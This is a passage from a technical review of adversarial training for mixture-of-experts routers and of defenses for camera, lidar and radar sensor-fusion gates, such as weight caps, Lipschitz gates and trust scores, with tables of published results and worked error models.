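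The next step was to keep the trained routers fixed and train the experts on attacks as well. This raised overall robustness again, but the fixed routers now changed their choices more often. This is probably because a router's choice also depends on the features it receives, and retraining the earlier layers changes those features.

### Training the routers and experts in turn

Training everything on attacks at once didn't solve the problem either. In the main experiments, it gave the mixture a robust accuracy of 45.57%, compared with 48.12% for the small ordinary network. Chen and colleagues therefore developed AdvMoE, which lets the two parts adapt to each other. Let $\phi$ be the parameters of the routers, $\psi$ those of the rest of the network, and $\ell$ the training loss. The problem is

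$$\min_\psi\;\ell\big(\psi,\phi^*(\psi)\big),\qquad \phi^*(\psi)=\arg\min_\phi\;\ell(\psi,\phi).$$

The loss adds the error on clean images to a penalty for the largest change that an attack can cause in the predicted probabilities. Each training step has two halves:

1. Draw a batch of images, attack the current network, and update only the routers.
2. Draw a different batch, attack the network with its new routers, and update only the experts.

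Both lines of the formula minimise the same loss, so the ideal solution is the same as for training everything at once, and any benefit must come from the training process. Each half-step trains against a new attack on the current network, so neither part adapts to an outdated version of the other. The method also needs about twice the computing, which might explain some of the gain. However, when Chen and colleagues made the training attacks five times as long for every method, AdvMoE still scored 52.22%, compared with 46.79% for training everything at once.

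The next table gives robust accuracy under a 50-step gradient attack and under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. The ordinary network is the full-size ResNet-18, which uses all its channels for every picture.

| Images | Attack | Ordinary network | Mixture, trained at once | Mixture, AdvMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50-step | 50.13 | 45.57 | 51.83 |
| | AutoAttack | 44.72 | 40.42 | 45.13 |
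| CIFAR-100 | 50-step | 27.23 | 22.72 | 28.05 |
| | AutoAttack | 23.11 | 16.33 | 23.33 |

Across four image datasets and up to four network designs, AdvMoE beat the ordinary full-size network in 9 of 12 comparisons under the 50-step attack, by roughly 1 to 4 points. Under AutoAttack, the advantage was below one point in all four comparisons. Its advantage over the same mixture trained all at once held up much better, at 4.7 to 7.0 points under AutoAttack. This second comparison is more informative about how to train a gate because the network is the same in both cases.

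### Making the experts robust

Zhang, Xu and colleagues found their experts more vulnerable than their router, so they concentrated on the experts. When they trained their four-expert network on attacks in the usual way, its accuracy dropped suddenly between the 80th and 90th passes through the data. They trace the drop to the router, which had begun sending attacked images to an expert that training had left weak.

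Their method prepares the next expert in line. It adds a penalty to the usual loss under attack:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal L\big(F(x+\delta),y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_2(x+\delta),\,f_2(x)\big).$$

Here $F$ is the whole network and $f_2$ is the expert that the router ranks second on the attacked image. The KL term measures how far the attack moves that expert's output, using the same divergence as the constrained softmax. If a change in ranking moves this expert to first place, its output should still be close to its output on the clean image.

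Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the method reached 54.36%, compared with 44.17% for AdvMoE in the same tests. A mixture trained all at once with AdvMoE's loss reached 38.90%, though it had the best clean accuracy, 83.81% compared with about 76% for the other two. (The 50-step attack gives higher figures but, as noted earlier, it missed most of the successful attacks on the undefended network. AutoAttack reduced that network to 14.25%.)

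Strengthening the experts again made the routing less robust. Under 50-step attacks aimed at the router, accuracy was 78.91% after ordinary adversarial training and 72.28% with the new penalty. Clean accuracy differed by only 1.3 points, so most of the drop reflects weaker resistance to these attacks.

In another design, Zhang, Xu and colleagues average the outputs of two mixtures, with fixed weights of 0.7 for the robust mixture and 0.3 for the standard one. Because the weights are fixed and the probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the standard mixture can subtract at most 0.3 from the combined margin. The decision is therefore safe if the robust mixture keeps a margin above 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, under attack. This is the earlier joint rule for weight and content with $B=1$. After joint training, the pair classified 92.29% of clean images correctly and 54.55% under AutoAttack. An attack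 aimed only at the standard mixture reduced accuracy further, to 45.55%.

A gate can also fail to use its best expert. In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) added expert layers to ResNet-18 and trained it adversarially on CIFAR-100. They then bypassed the gate and sent every test image through one fixed expert. In three of the five versions, those with 4, 16 and 32 experts, some single experts withstood attacks better than the full gated network. The best reached about 25% accuracy under attack, up to 7.5 points above a network with no expert layers.

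The cause seems to be uneven training. These versions used the switch loss, a common penalty meant to spread the inputs over all the experts. Most inputs still went to a few experts, which therefore received most of the training on attacks. On clean images, the gate usually did at least as well as any single expert. With an entropy-based penalty, the gate spread the inputs more evenly and no single expert matched the full network. The full network was also generally more robust with this penalty, so the results don't support forcing everything through one expert. But a gate trained alongside robust experts won't necessarily send attacked inputs to them.

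In *Divided We Fall*, Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025) update the gate and the experts together. They first train nine experts separately, one on clean images, four on single-step attacks and four on multi-step attacks. They then add a softmax gate and train the whole system for 100 more passes on a mixture of all three kinds of image. They vary the attack strength at random so the system doesn't adapt to a single setting. Every expert contributes to every answer, which avoids the sudden switches of a sparse router but takes about nine times as much computation as running one expert.

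On CIFAR-10, the nine-expert system classified 91.19% of clean images correctly and 64.37% under a 50-step attack. A single network trained on multi-step attacks reached 87.99% and 58.26%, and AdvMoE reached 88.27% and 44.01%. The figures under attack are probably too high for all three systems, since an undefended ResNet-18 kept 36.95% in the same test, whereas the undefended mixture of Chen and colleagues fell to 0% under an attack with the same limit on pixel changes. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, AdvMoE dropped from 42.68% to 8.13% when the attack used 100 steps and three restarts, while the nine-expert system dropped only from 63.88% to 63.69%.

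Meymani and Razavi-Far did not train a version with frozen experts, so we can't tell from their results how much joint training added. Before the gate existed, the nine experts were already diverse, and eight had been trained on attacks.

### Hardening one sensor can weaken another

In sensor systems, making one stream more robust can also shift the network's reliance onto a weaker one. The linear model from the previous section shows how. With an equal split of the shared part, noise in stream 1 caused an error of 2 and noise in stream 2 caused an error of 3.

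Now suppose the trainer adds noise only to stream 2. The best response is to take the whole shared part from stream 1. Noise in stream 2 then causes an error of 2, but noise in stream 1 causes an error of 5. The training has limited the effect of stream 2 as intended, but it has more than doubled the damage that stream 1 can do.

Real detectors often rely on one sensor from the start. *Towards Robust Sensor Fusion in Visual Perception* (Wang, Wu and Vorobeychik, 2020), an early version of the camera-lidar study described above, trained networks to detect whether a car was directly ahead. Moving the lidar points on the car never fooled the fused networks, although similar attacks easily fooled a network that used only lidar. Attacks on the camera image remained highly effective. The fused networks seem to have resisted the lidar attacks largely by relying on the camera. Training such a network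 to rely less on the camera would make the weakness of its lidar branch matter more.

Wang and colleagues tested this with object detectors in the full study. On the Waymo driving data, training on attacks against the whole image lowered clean precision and made the detectors much less robust to lidar attacks. Training on lidar attacks had a milder effect. It reduced an early-fusion detector's clean precision from 0.361 to 0.301, or to 0.338 if the attacks moved only the points on cars, and usually made the detector less robust to image attacks. One late-fusion detector trained on attacks that moved only the points on cars stayed as robust to image attacks as before.

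The experiments on KITTI show the same pattern in a second set of street scenes. Wang and colleagues plot robustness as curves but give exact figures for clean precision, which the next table lists. The AVOD scores aren't comparable with the others because AVOD is a different kind of camera-lidar detector and its scores cover only cars.

| Detector | No attacks in training | Image attacks | Lidar attacks | Both | Both, on cars only |
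|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 0.478 | 0.411 | 0.398 | 0.424 | 0.446 |
| Late fusion | 0.450 | 0.403 | 0.403 | 0.405 | 0.428 |
| AVOD | 0.744 | 0.685 | 0.653 | 0.672 | 0.713 |

Training the AVOD detector on attacks against one sensor made it slightly more robust to those attacks but less robust to attacks on the other sensor. Training it on both together kept the gain against lidar attacks and made it far more robust to image attacks than training on lidar attacks alone did.

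The other detectors benefited less. On Waymo, training on both sensors made early fusion more robust to attacks on the whole image or the whole lidar cloud. Late fusion remained worse than the original against image attacks, and all the retrained detectors did worse than the originals against lidar attacks confined to cars. Restricting the training attacks to cars gave better results in almost every case, even against attacks on the entire input.

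The linear model explains the harm to the other sensor but not all of these results. It predicts no loss of clean accuracy and that training on image attacks will at least help against image attacks. On Waymo, that training mostly didn't help. Wang and colleagues suggest that attacks on the whole image made the detectors too cautious. For example, one detector drew a far too large box around a car. Without a gate, the detectors could rely less on an attacked sensor only by relying less on it all the time.

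### When frozen encoders are good enough

A gate that excludes the attacked stream doesn't need that stream's encoder to be robust. It needs the remaining encoders to be accurate on clean inputs, which ordinary training already provides. Let $p$ be the probability that the gate excludes the right stream under attack. Let $A_{\text{rest}}$ be the accuracy of the system when it does, and $A_{\text{miss}}$ the accuracy when it doesn't. Then

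$$A=p\,A_{\text{rest}}+(1-p)\,A_{\text{miss}}.$$

Suppose that $A_{\text{rest}}$ is 0.90 and that a missed attack reduces accuracy to 0.10. Suppose also that training the encoders on attacks would raise accuracy under a missed attack to 0.50 but lower $A_{\text{rest}}$ to 0.85, in line with the losses in clean precision that Wang and colleagues found.

| Gate excludes the right stream | Frozen encoders | Encoders trained on attacks |
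|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 60% of the time | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Hardening the encoders helps a great deal when the gate is unreliable, but makes the system slightly worse when the gate is reliable, because attacked features then rarely get through and the hardened encoders are less accurate in every other case. The estimate of $p$ has to come from adaptive attacks.

Even a gate that perfectly excludes an attacked stream isn't enough if that stream contains information the others lack. In the Kinetics-Sounds experiment, the jointly trained model did better with attacked pictures than with none, so a gate that correctly removed them would have lowered its accuracy. A more robust picture encoder would have kept some of the information. The encoders also have to withstand at least part of the attack in any two-sensor system where the gate can't tell which sensor is wrong.

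The clean streams must also stay clean until they reach the gate. If the camera and lidar encoders exchange features through attention in their early layers, an attack on the camera alters the lidar features before the gate weighs them. An object that corrupts the data from several sensors at once has the same effect. In either case, the system resembles a mixture of experts, and the router experiments are the better guide to what a robust gate can do.

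If the encoders do need hardening, the gate needs further training afterwards, or the trainer can alternate between the two, as in AdvMoE. Otherwise the gate may lose some of its robustness, as the routers did when Chen and colleagues retrained the layers around them. Similarly, if a manufacturer installs a better camera encoder in an ordinary update and keeps the old gate, the gate may no longer detect attacks, because it learned to do so from the old encoder's features.

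## How much tolerance of ordinary sensor failure do these defenses give up?

Designers add gates to shift weight away from a failed sensor, and each of the three defenses either restricts those shifts or retrains the gate that makes them. The loss of tolerance is easiest to calculate for a cap on two streams. If neither weight may exceed $c$, neither can fall below $1-c$. A dead camera therefore keeps at least $1-c$ of the weight, even when the gate correctly detects the failure. An attacker who manipulates the gate can still raise the attacked stream's weight to $c$.

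Suppose a camera and a lidar both estimate the distance to a car 40 metres ahead, and the camera fails and reports zero. The best possible gate then gives a fused estimate of 36 metres if each sensor's weight is capped at 0.9, and 20 metres if it is capped at 0.5.

### The best cap in a simple model

Let a benign failure occur with probability $p$ and put one stream's report off by $M$. Let an attack occur with probability $q$ and put a report off by $N$. The other stream is always correct, and the gate recognises every benign failure but falls for every attack. The expected squared error is then

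$$E(c)=p\,(1-c)^2M^2+q\,c^2N^2.$$

Its derivative is $-2p(1-c)M^2+2qcN^2$, which is zero at

$$c^*=\frac{pM^2}{pM^2+qN^2}.$$

Two weights that sum to one can't both be below 1/2, so the best cap is 1/2 whenever the formula gives less. If 90% of bad events are benign and attacks cause errors of the same size as benign failures, the best cap is 0.9. If attacks cause errors three times as large, their squared errors are nine times as large, and the best cap is 0.5. The 90% and the factor of three are invented to illustrate the tradeoff, so these caps aren't recommendations for a real car.

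The formula also shows how much the cap reduces the expected squared error. Without a cap, this error is $qN^2$, and the best cap, $c^*$, lowers it to $c^*qN^2$. A best cap of 0.9 removes a tenth of the error, and a best cap of 0.5 removes half. When benign failures dominate, the best cap is close to 1 and reduces the error very little.

A designer who ignores the probabilities of attack and failure and minimises the worst single error would set the cap to 1/2 whenever attacks do at least as much damage as failures. This fixes both weights at 1/2, so the gate has no effect. With errors of equal size and 90% of them benign, the average squared error per bad event is $0.25M^2$, compared with $0.09M^2$ at the best cap, 0.9, and $0.10M^2$ with no cap. The worst squared error, however, falls to $0.25M^2$ from $0.81M^2$ at a cap of 0.9.

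One reason to lean towards the worst case is that attackers help to determine $q$ and $N$. They will strike more often if attacks work, and without a bound on content they can make $N$ as large as they like. Clipping the content therefore allows a looser cap. In the example where $N=3M$, halving $N$ raises the best cap from 0.5 to 0.8.

Squared error suits a distance estimate better than a yes-or-no decision. If the lidar output supports the correct answer by a margin of 4 and the dead camera contributes 0, equal weights still give a margin of 2, so the decision is still correct. The weight left on the camera becomes dangerous when the failed camera gives a confident wrong output, because a margin of −4 cancels the lidar completely.

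Adding a third sensor avoids much of the loss in failure tolerance. With a cap of 0.5, the gate can drop one dead sensor and divide the weight between the other two. The loss returns when two sensors fail together, because the one still working can have at most half the weight.

### Objects that only one sensor can see

A cap can also cause errors when every sensor is working. Suppose the camera detects an obstacle and gives it a score of 3, while the lidar and radar miss it and each give −2. The fused score is positive only if the camera has more than 0.4 of the weight. A cap of 0.5 allows this, but a cap of 0.4 doesn't, even if the gate has learned that the camera is the best sensor for such objects.

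An attacker who inserts a phantom obstacle into the camera image can produce the same three scores. The cap of 0.4 then prevents a false alarm, while the cap of 0.5 allows one. No cap can distinguish the two cases, because the scenes differ but the scores are the same.

### What is adaptivity worth in practice?

In the model, the gate recognises every benign failure. Real gates miss some, so a cap usually reduces tolerance of these failures by less than the formula implies.

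An older experiment shows how much worse they can be. *Robust Deep Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion using Fusion Weight Regularization and Target Learning* (Shim, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) compared a network with no gate, an ordinary learned gate and a new design, ARGate. One task was to recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting, from nine channels of motion data. The other was to use fifteen channels of car data to identify which of ten people was driving. For the tests with failures, noise replaced randomly chosen channels in two-thirds of both the training and the test examples.

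ARGate trains a small extra network on each channel alone. If that network predicts badly, the channel should probably get little weight. ARGate therefore sets a target for each channel's fusion weight that never rises as the network's error rises, and penalizes the gate for missing it. The finished system runs without the extra networks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Working channels | No gate | Ordinary gate | ARGate |
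|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | 9 of 9 | 94.1 | 94.5 | 96.7 |
| | 5 of 9 | 86.7 | 86.8 | 88.8 |
| | 1 of 9 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 69.6 |
| Driver | 15 of 15 | 95.5 | 95.8 | 96.8 |
| | 8 of 15 | 83.5 | 80.6 | 86.9 |
| | 5 of 15 | 65.4 | 62.2 | 73.9 |

When channels failed, the ordinary gate gained less than a point on the first task and lost about three points on the second, so restricting such a gate would give up almost no tolerance of sensor failure. ARGate, however, gained up to 8.5 points over using no gate, and its gains on both tasks were largest when the fewest channels worked.

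Even so, it moved less weight than one might expect. Shim and colleagues plotted the weight given to one accelerometer channel in tests where eight of the nine channels were noise. When that channel was the only one working, a simpler version of ARGate mostly gave it between 0.33 and 0.45. More than half the weight stayed on noise, so a cap of 0.5 would rarely have taken effect. The ordinary gate often gave the same channel about 0.4 when that channel was noise.

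More recent gates can still do worse than fixed weights. *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this on CREMA-D, a set of clips for recognising emotions from sound and pictures, and gives two reasons. First, a widely used way of estimating a stream's uncertainty failed to detect mild noise in the pictures, and still gave them considerable weight when the noise was extreme. Second, training had made the network rely on the sound, which is easier to learn from, so when the gate lowered the weight of the pictures for being uncertain, it further reduced the influence of a stream that already had too little.

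Their remedy trains a small network to predict how much noise was added to a stream during training, and separately measures how far the output changes when each stream is removed. Each stream's weight is inversely proportional to the product of these two values. With noise affecting half the data, the method's accuracy on CREMA-D fell from 70.0% to 67.5%. The best earlier dynamic method lost nearly as many points as plain late fusion, falling from 68.6% to 60.3% while plain fusion fell from 58.8% to 49.5%.

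This remedy would conflict with a simple cap on the fusion weights. Wei and colleagues measured a reliance of 1.6 on the sound and 0.4 on the pictures. On clean inputs they give the pictures a weight of 0.8 and the sound 0.2, so that weight times reliance is equal for both. Capping both weights at 0.5 would leave the sound with four times the influence of the pictures. A cap should limit a stream's effect on the output, and the fusion weight alone can be a poor measure of that effect.

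### Confidence and competence

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* tested the confidence gate mentioned earlier, which didn't help when text failed, and also a gate based on what it calls competence. It measures a stream's competence by training a classifier to tell the stream's recent inputs from reference inputs collected while the stream was working. The more easily the classifier tells them apart, the less weight the stream receives. The table gives error rates under plain averaging and under competence gating. An outage here means that the experimenters shifted and rescaled one stream and added noise to it.

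| Data | Both working | Text or speech fails | Other stream fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts on climate | 0.227 → 0.254 | 0.450 → 0.309 | 0.330 → 0.240 |
| Kyiv news channel | 0.233 → 0.227 | 0.480 → 0.482 | 0.293 → 0.230 |
| CMU-MOSI film reviews | 0.331 → 0.333 | 0.511 → 0.431 | 0.320 → 0.322 |

Competence gating helped in four of the six outages and made almost no difference in the other two. On Reddit it raised the clean error rate by 2.7 points, although the paper describes it as harmless in clean conditions.

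Confidence gating had the same error rate as plain averaging in every case. The paper's explanation is that failed streams stay confident. That may well be true, but with only two streams and two possible answers, the error rates had to be the same. Each stream gives a probability $p_i$ for "yes", and its weight is proportional to the larger of $p_i$ and $1-p_i$. If the streams disagree, the plain average is already on the same side of 0.5 as the stream whose probability is farther from 0.5, and giving that stream extra weight moves the average further in the same direction. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, for example, the plain average is 0.55 and the weighted one is 0.57. A fair test of confidence gating would need more streams or more than two possible answers.

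The competence measure needs a collection of recent inputs, which is a drawback for security. It can easily detect a failure that lasts for hours, but an attack on a few frames would barely change the collection. A harmless change of surroundings, such as driving into an unfamiliar city, could also look like a failure.

A gate's ability to adapt depends largely on being trained with sensor failures. Without lidar, the camera-lidar detectors of Zhang and colleagues scored up to 34.7, but only 5.2 when training had included no examples with the lidar missing. In *Robust Cross-Modal Foundation Model Perception for Underwater Robots under Degraded Visual Conditions* (2026), a gate trained on clean data gave inconsistent results as the view got worse, while one trained on degraded images stayed much more accurate. Better training can also avoid part of the trade-off. Yang, Wei and colleagues raised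 clean, attacked and missing-stream accuracy together on Kinetics-Sounds.

### Removing a stream that is missing

The simplest way to relax a weight cap is to suspend it when a sensor sends no data. If the camera's cable breaks, the system can remove the camera from the sum and give the lidar all the weight, instead of leaving a weight of $1-c$ on the failed camera.

The caps must then rise as streams disappear. Three streams can each have a cap of 0.4, but two need caps of at least 0.5, and a single remaining stream has a weight of 1. An attacker who controls the lidar would therefore benefit from disabling the camera. Blocking the camera's messages or blinding it with a bright light is easier than forging a convincing image, and it would raise the lidar's weight from 0.5 to 1.

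An attacker gains less by faking the absence of the stream it controls. This removes whatever only that sensor could detect, but it gives the attacker no influence over the rest. In a three-sensor system, it also leaves only two sensors, so if one of them then develops a fault, their disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong.

It therefore matters how the system decides that a stream is missing. An attacker on the lidar would find it hard to influence a hardware signal from the camera, but easier to influence a learned comparison of the two sensors. Zhou and colleagues sketch a design that switches smoothly between a camera-only pathway, a radar-dominant pathway and a fused one. The switch would depend on both sensors' uncertainty and the agreement between them, so an attacker on either sensor might be able to trigger it.

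Removal also does nothing about a sensor that has failed but keeps transmitting, such as a camera that has mud on its lens or repeats an old frame.

### Relaxing the cap on outside evidence

A more flexible rule raises a stream's cap only on evidence that the stream can't affect. For example, the lidar's cap might rise when a separate light sensor detects darkness or when the camera's image is black. An attack on the lidar then doesn't change its cap, so the guarantees for a fixed cap still apply.

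In the expected-loss model, varying the lidar's cap with outside evidence of camera failure can reduce total error. Suppose there are 90 camera failures and 10 attacks on the lidar, each causing an error of size 1. The evidence is present in 80 of the failures and, by coincidence, in 2 of the attacks. The best cap on the lidar's weight is then 0.98 when the evidence is present and 0.56 when it is absent. The total squared error is 6.4, compared with 9.0 for a single cap of 0.9 and 10 for no cap.

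But attackers can wait until dark, when the lidar's cap is 0.98. If all 10 attacks happen then, the total rises to 11.5, which is worse than having no cap. The designer has to choose the relaxed cap based on how attackers will act once they know the rule, and past attacks may be a poor guide to that.

The rule also misses failures that leave no outside evidence. Weather data can show fog but not a smear on one lens, so when a lens is smeared, the cap stays tight and the failed sensor keeps its share of influence.

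### Limiting how fast the weights change

A designer can also limit how much a weight may change from one frame to the next. If the limit is 0.05, even the largest spoof can move a weight by at most 0.05 in its first frame, which a Lipschitz constraint can't guarantee.

Limiting how fast a weight can change delays the response to a sensor failure. When glare struck in the first example, the camera's weight had to fall from 0.67 to 0.04. At a maximum change of 0.05 per frame, this takes 13 frames, or 1.3 seconds at ten frames per second. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers 36 metres in that time while still relying partly on a blinded camera.

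Limiting only how fast weights rise still keeps a failed sensor's weight from falling quickly, because the weights sum to one. If the camera's weight drops by 0.6 in one frame, the other streams gain a total of 0.6 in the same frame, and an attacker may control one of them. As a safe fallback, the system could send the freed weight to a constant input that makes the car slow down, but an attacker could then use this fallback to stop the car.

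A rate limit therefore protects best against brief attacks, and it protects least when a sensor fails suddenly. It only delays a persistent attacker, because any gate that eventually drops a failed sensor will also drop a working one that an attacker has made to look failed for long enough. This follows from the earlier argument about a path from a healthy input to a failed one.

### Trust that builds up over time

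Memory can do more than slow the weights down. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, keep a running trust score for each of several cars and roadside units that send their detections to a central computer. Each score is the mean of a Beta distribution, $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, where $\alpha$ counts evidence in favour and $\beta$ evidence against. The updates are

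$$\alpha\leftarrow\alpha+\sum_k s_k v_k,\qquad \beta\leftarrow\beta+\sum_k\omega_k s_k(1-v_k).$$

Here $v_k$ runs from 0 for a contradiction to 1 for a confirmation, and $s_k$ is the confidence in that piece of evidence. The factor $\omega_k$ is 1 for favourable evidence and larger for clearly unfavourable evidence, so trust is easier to lose than to gain. Between updates, the score can drift back towards its starting value. When the computer combines reports about an object's position and speed, a source with a low trust score has less effect.

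MATE counts a missed object as a contradiction only if the object was in the source's view. It traces the lidar's rays to work out which areas are hidden behind vehicles and buildings. This partly addresses the second drawback, because an object that only one source can see no longer counts against the others. But the check accounts only for blocked views, so MATE could still penalize a lidar for missing a black car in plain sight that returns too little light to detect.

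Hallyburton and Pajic simulated city junctions with four sources and let an attacker insert stationary false objects into one source's detections. Their method, MATE, removed 94% of the resulting error in the combined picture. With two sources under attack and moving false objects, the average reduction was 76%. They warn that the method is weaker when attackers coordinate their false objects, and that it can't check a source whose view hardly overlaps with any other.

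If a defense lowers trust faster than it restores it, trust stays low long after a benign failure ends. Suppose a source starts with $\alpha=8$ and $\beta=2$, a trust of 0.8, and contradictions count three times as much as confirmations. Five contradictions raise $\beta$ to 17 and lower the trust to 0.32. Without any drift, the source then needs 60 confirmations to return to 0.8. If each frame supplies one piece of evidence at ten frames per second, trust takes six seconds to recover from half a second of glare.

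An attacker can also hide one false report among many true ones. If a source reports 19 real objects and 1 false one in every frame, its trust settles at $19/(19+3)$, or 0.86. Lowering it to 0.5 would require raising the penalty factor from 3 to 19, but an honest source that made one mistake in twenty reports would also fall to 0.5.

*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) found this trade-off in tests on attacks that faked or removed a single object. With larger penalties, MATE detected more attackers but also raised more false alarms about honest sources. Even with the largest penalty, it detected fewer spoofing attacks and raised more false alarms than SABER, the method proposed in the paper. SABER is less effective against short attacks. When sources shared finished detections, its success against false objects rose sharply as attack length increased from 7 to 10 frames, so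 a shorter attack may end before SABER has lowered its trust in the attacking source.

Subtle attacks are another difficulty. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) calculated trust scores from real recordings of GPS spoofing, including about 158,000 observations from a drone. The scores of honest and spoofed signals moved closer together as the attacks became stealthier.

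GLST, He and colleagues' defense for vehicles that share features, recalculates each vehicle's trust score in every frame. The score combines three comparisons: how far the vehicle's features are from the other vehicles', how far they deviate in the regions that matter most, and how closely their spatial pattern matches the receiving vehicle's. GLST then multiplies the attention weights by this score.

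The defense's average precision was 0.82, 0.79, 0.67 and 0.67 against one, two, three and four attackers whose false features imitated honest ones, compared with 0.91 when nobody attacked. A rival defense that only compares features between vehicles scored 0.85 against one attacker but 0.25 against two, because the attackers' features resembled each other and so appeared trustworthy.

He and colleagues assume that the receiving vehicle is honest, and they report no test with a failed sensor. If the receiving vehicle's own lidar failed, honest partners would look wrong by comparison. A partner that sees around a corner would also report different data from the receiver's, and might be trusted less just when its view is most useful. Since GLST has no memory, it can restore trust as soon as a fault clears, but it can't use an attacker's past behaviour.

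### The defenses on the same four cases

The table compares a cap of 0.5 on the weight of each of three streams, a Lipschitz-constrained gate, and the odd-one-out gate trained on single-stream attacks. The Lipschitz gate uses the constant from the earlier camera example, 0.0023, which is just large enough for the gate to lower the camera's weight by 0.6 when the image goes black.

| Case | Cap of 0.5 | Lipschitz gate | Odd-one-out gate |
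|---|---|---|---|
| Small perturbation | Weights can still move anywhere below the cap | Weights barely move | Usually excludes the attacked stream |
| Large spoof | Weight stops at 0.5 | Weights can move as far as in a real fault | Not tested |
| Dead sensor | Can drop one of three | Can drop it if the input changes enough | Depends on the training examples |
| Fog on camera and lidar | Radar gets at most half | Small shift in weight | Can't rely on radar alone |

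The Lipschitz gate works best against small perturbations because it guarantees that the camera's weight hardly changes, whereas the cap would let that weight rise to 0.5 or fall to zero. The trained gate has no such guarantee, but it also protects against false content, which the other two do not address.

The ranking of the defenses changes under a large spoof, because only the cap is certain to keep the attacked stream's weight at or below 0.5. Yang and colleagues tested the odd-one-out gate only on small changes, so its response to an entirely false but plausible stream is unknown.

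A dead sensor should be the easiest case for the odd-one-out gate, since a blank image differs plainly from the input of two working sensors. But the gate's training data included attacks and no blank images, so it may still fail on them, as detectors trained without examples of missing lidar scored just 5.2 when the lidar was missing. The gate's false alarms on clean inputs seem to matter less, since they hardly affected accuracy on the kitchen videos.

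Fog is harder for all three defenses. A light fog that brightens every colour value by 0.1 moves the camera image by 52 units, a fifth as far as a black image does. The Lipschitz gate can lower the camera's weight by at most 0.12 in response, even if the fog has hidden the road ahead. This limit depends on how far the image moves, which is a poor measure of how much useful information it has lost.

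Fog can also blind the camera and lidar together while the radar keeps working. Suppose a stopped car is ahead, and the camera and lidar each score "obstacle" at −1 while the radar scores it at 3. A gate with a cap of 0.5 can still reach a fused score of 1, and the car brakes. The odd-one-out gate looks for one stream that disagrees with the rest, which here is the radar. Excluding it would leave only the two sensors that can't detect the stopped car. Excluding the camera or the lidar would be better, but each of the gate's fusion networks uses at least two streams, so at least one fogged sensor always remains.
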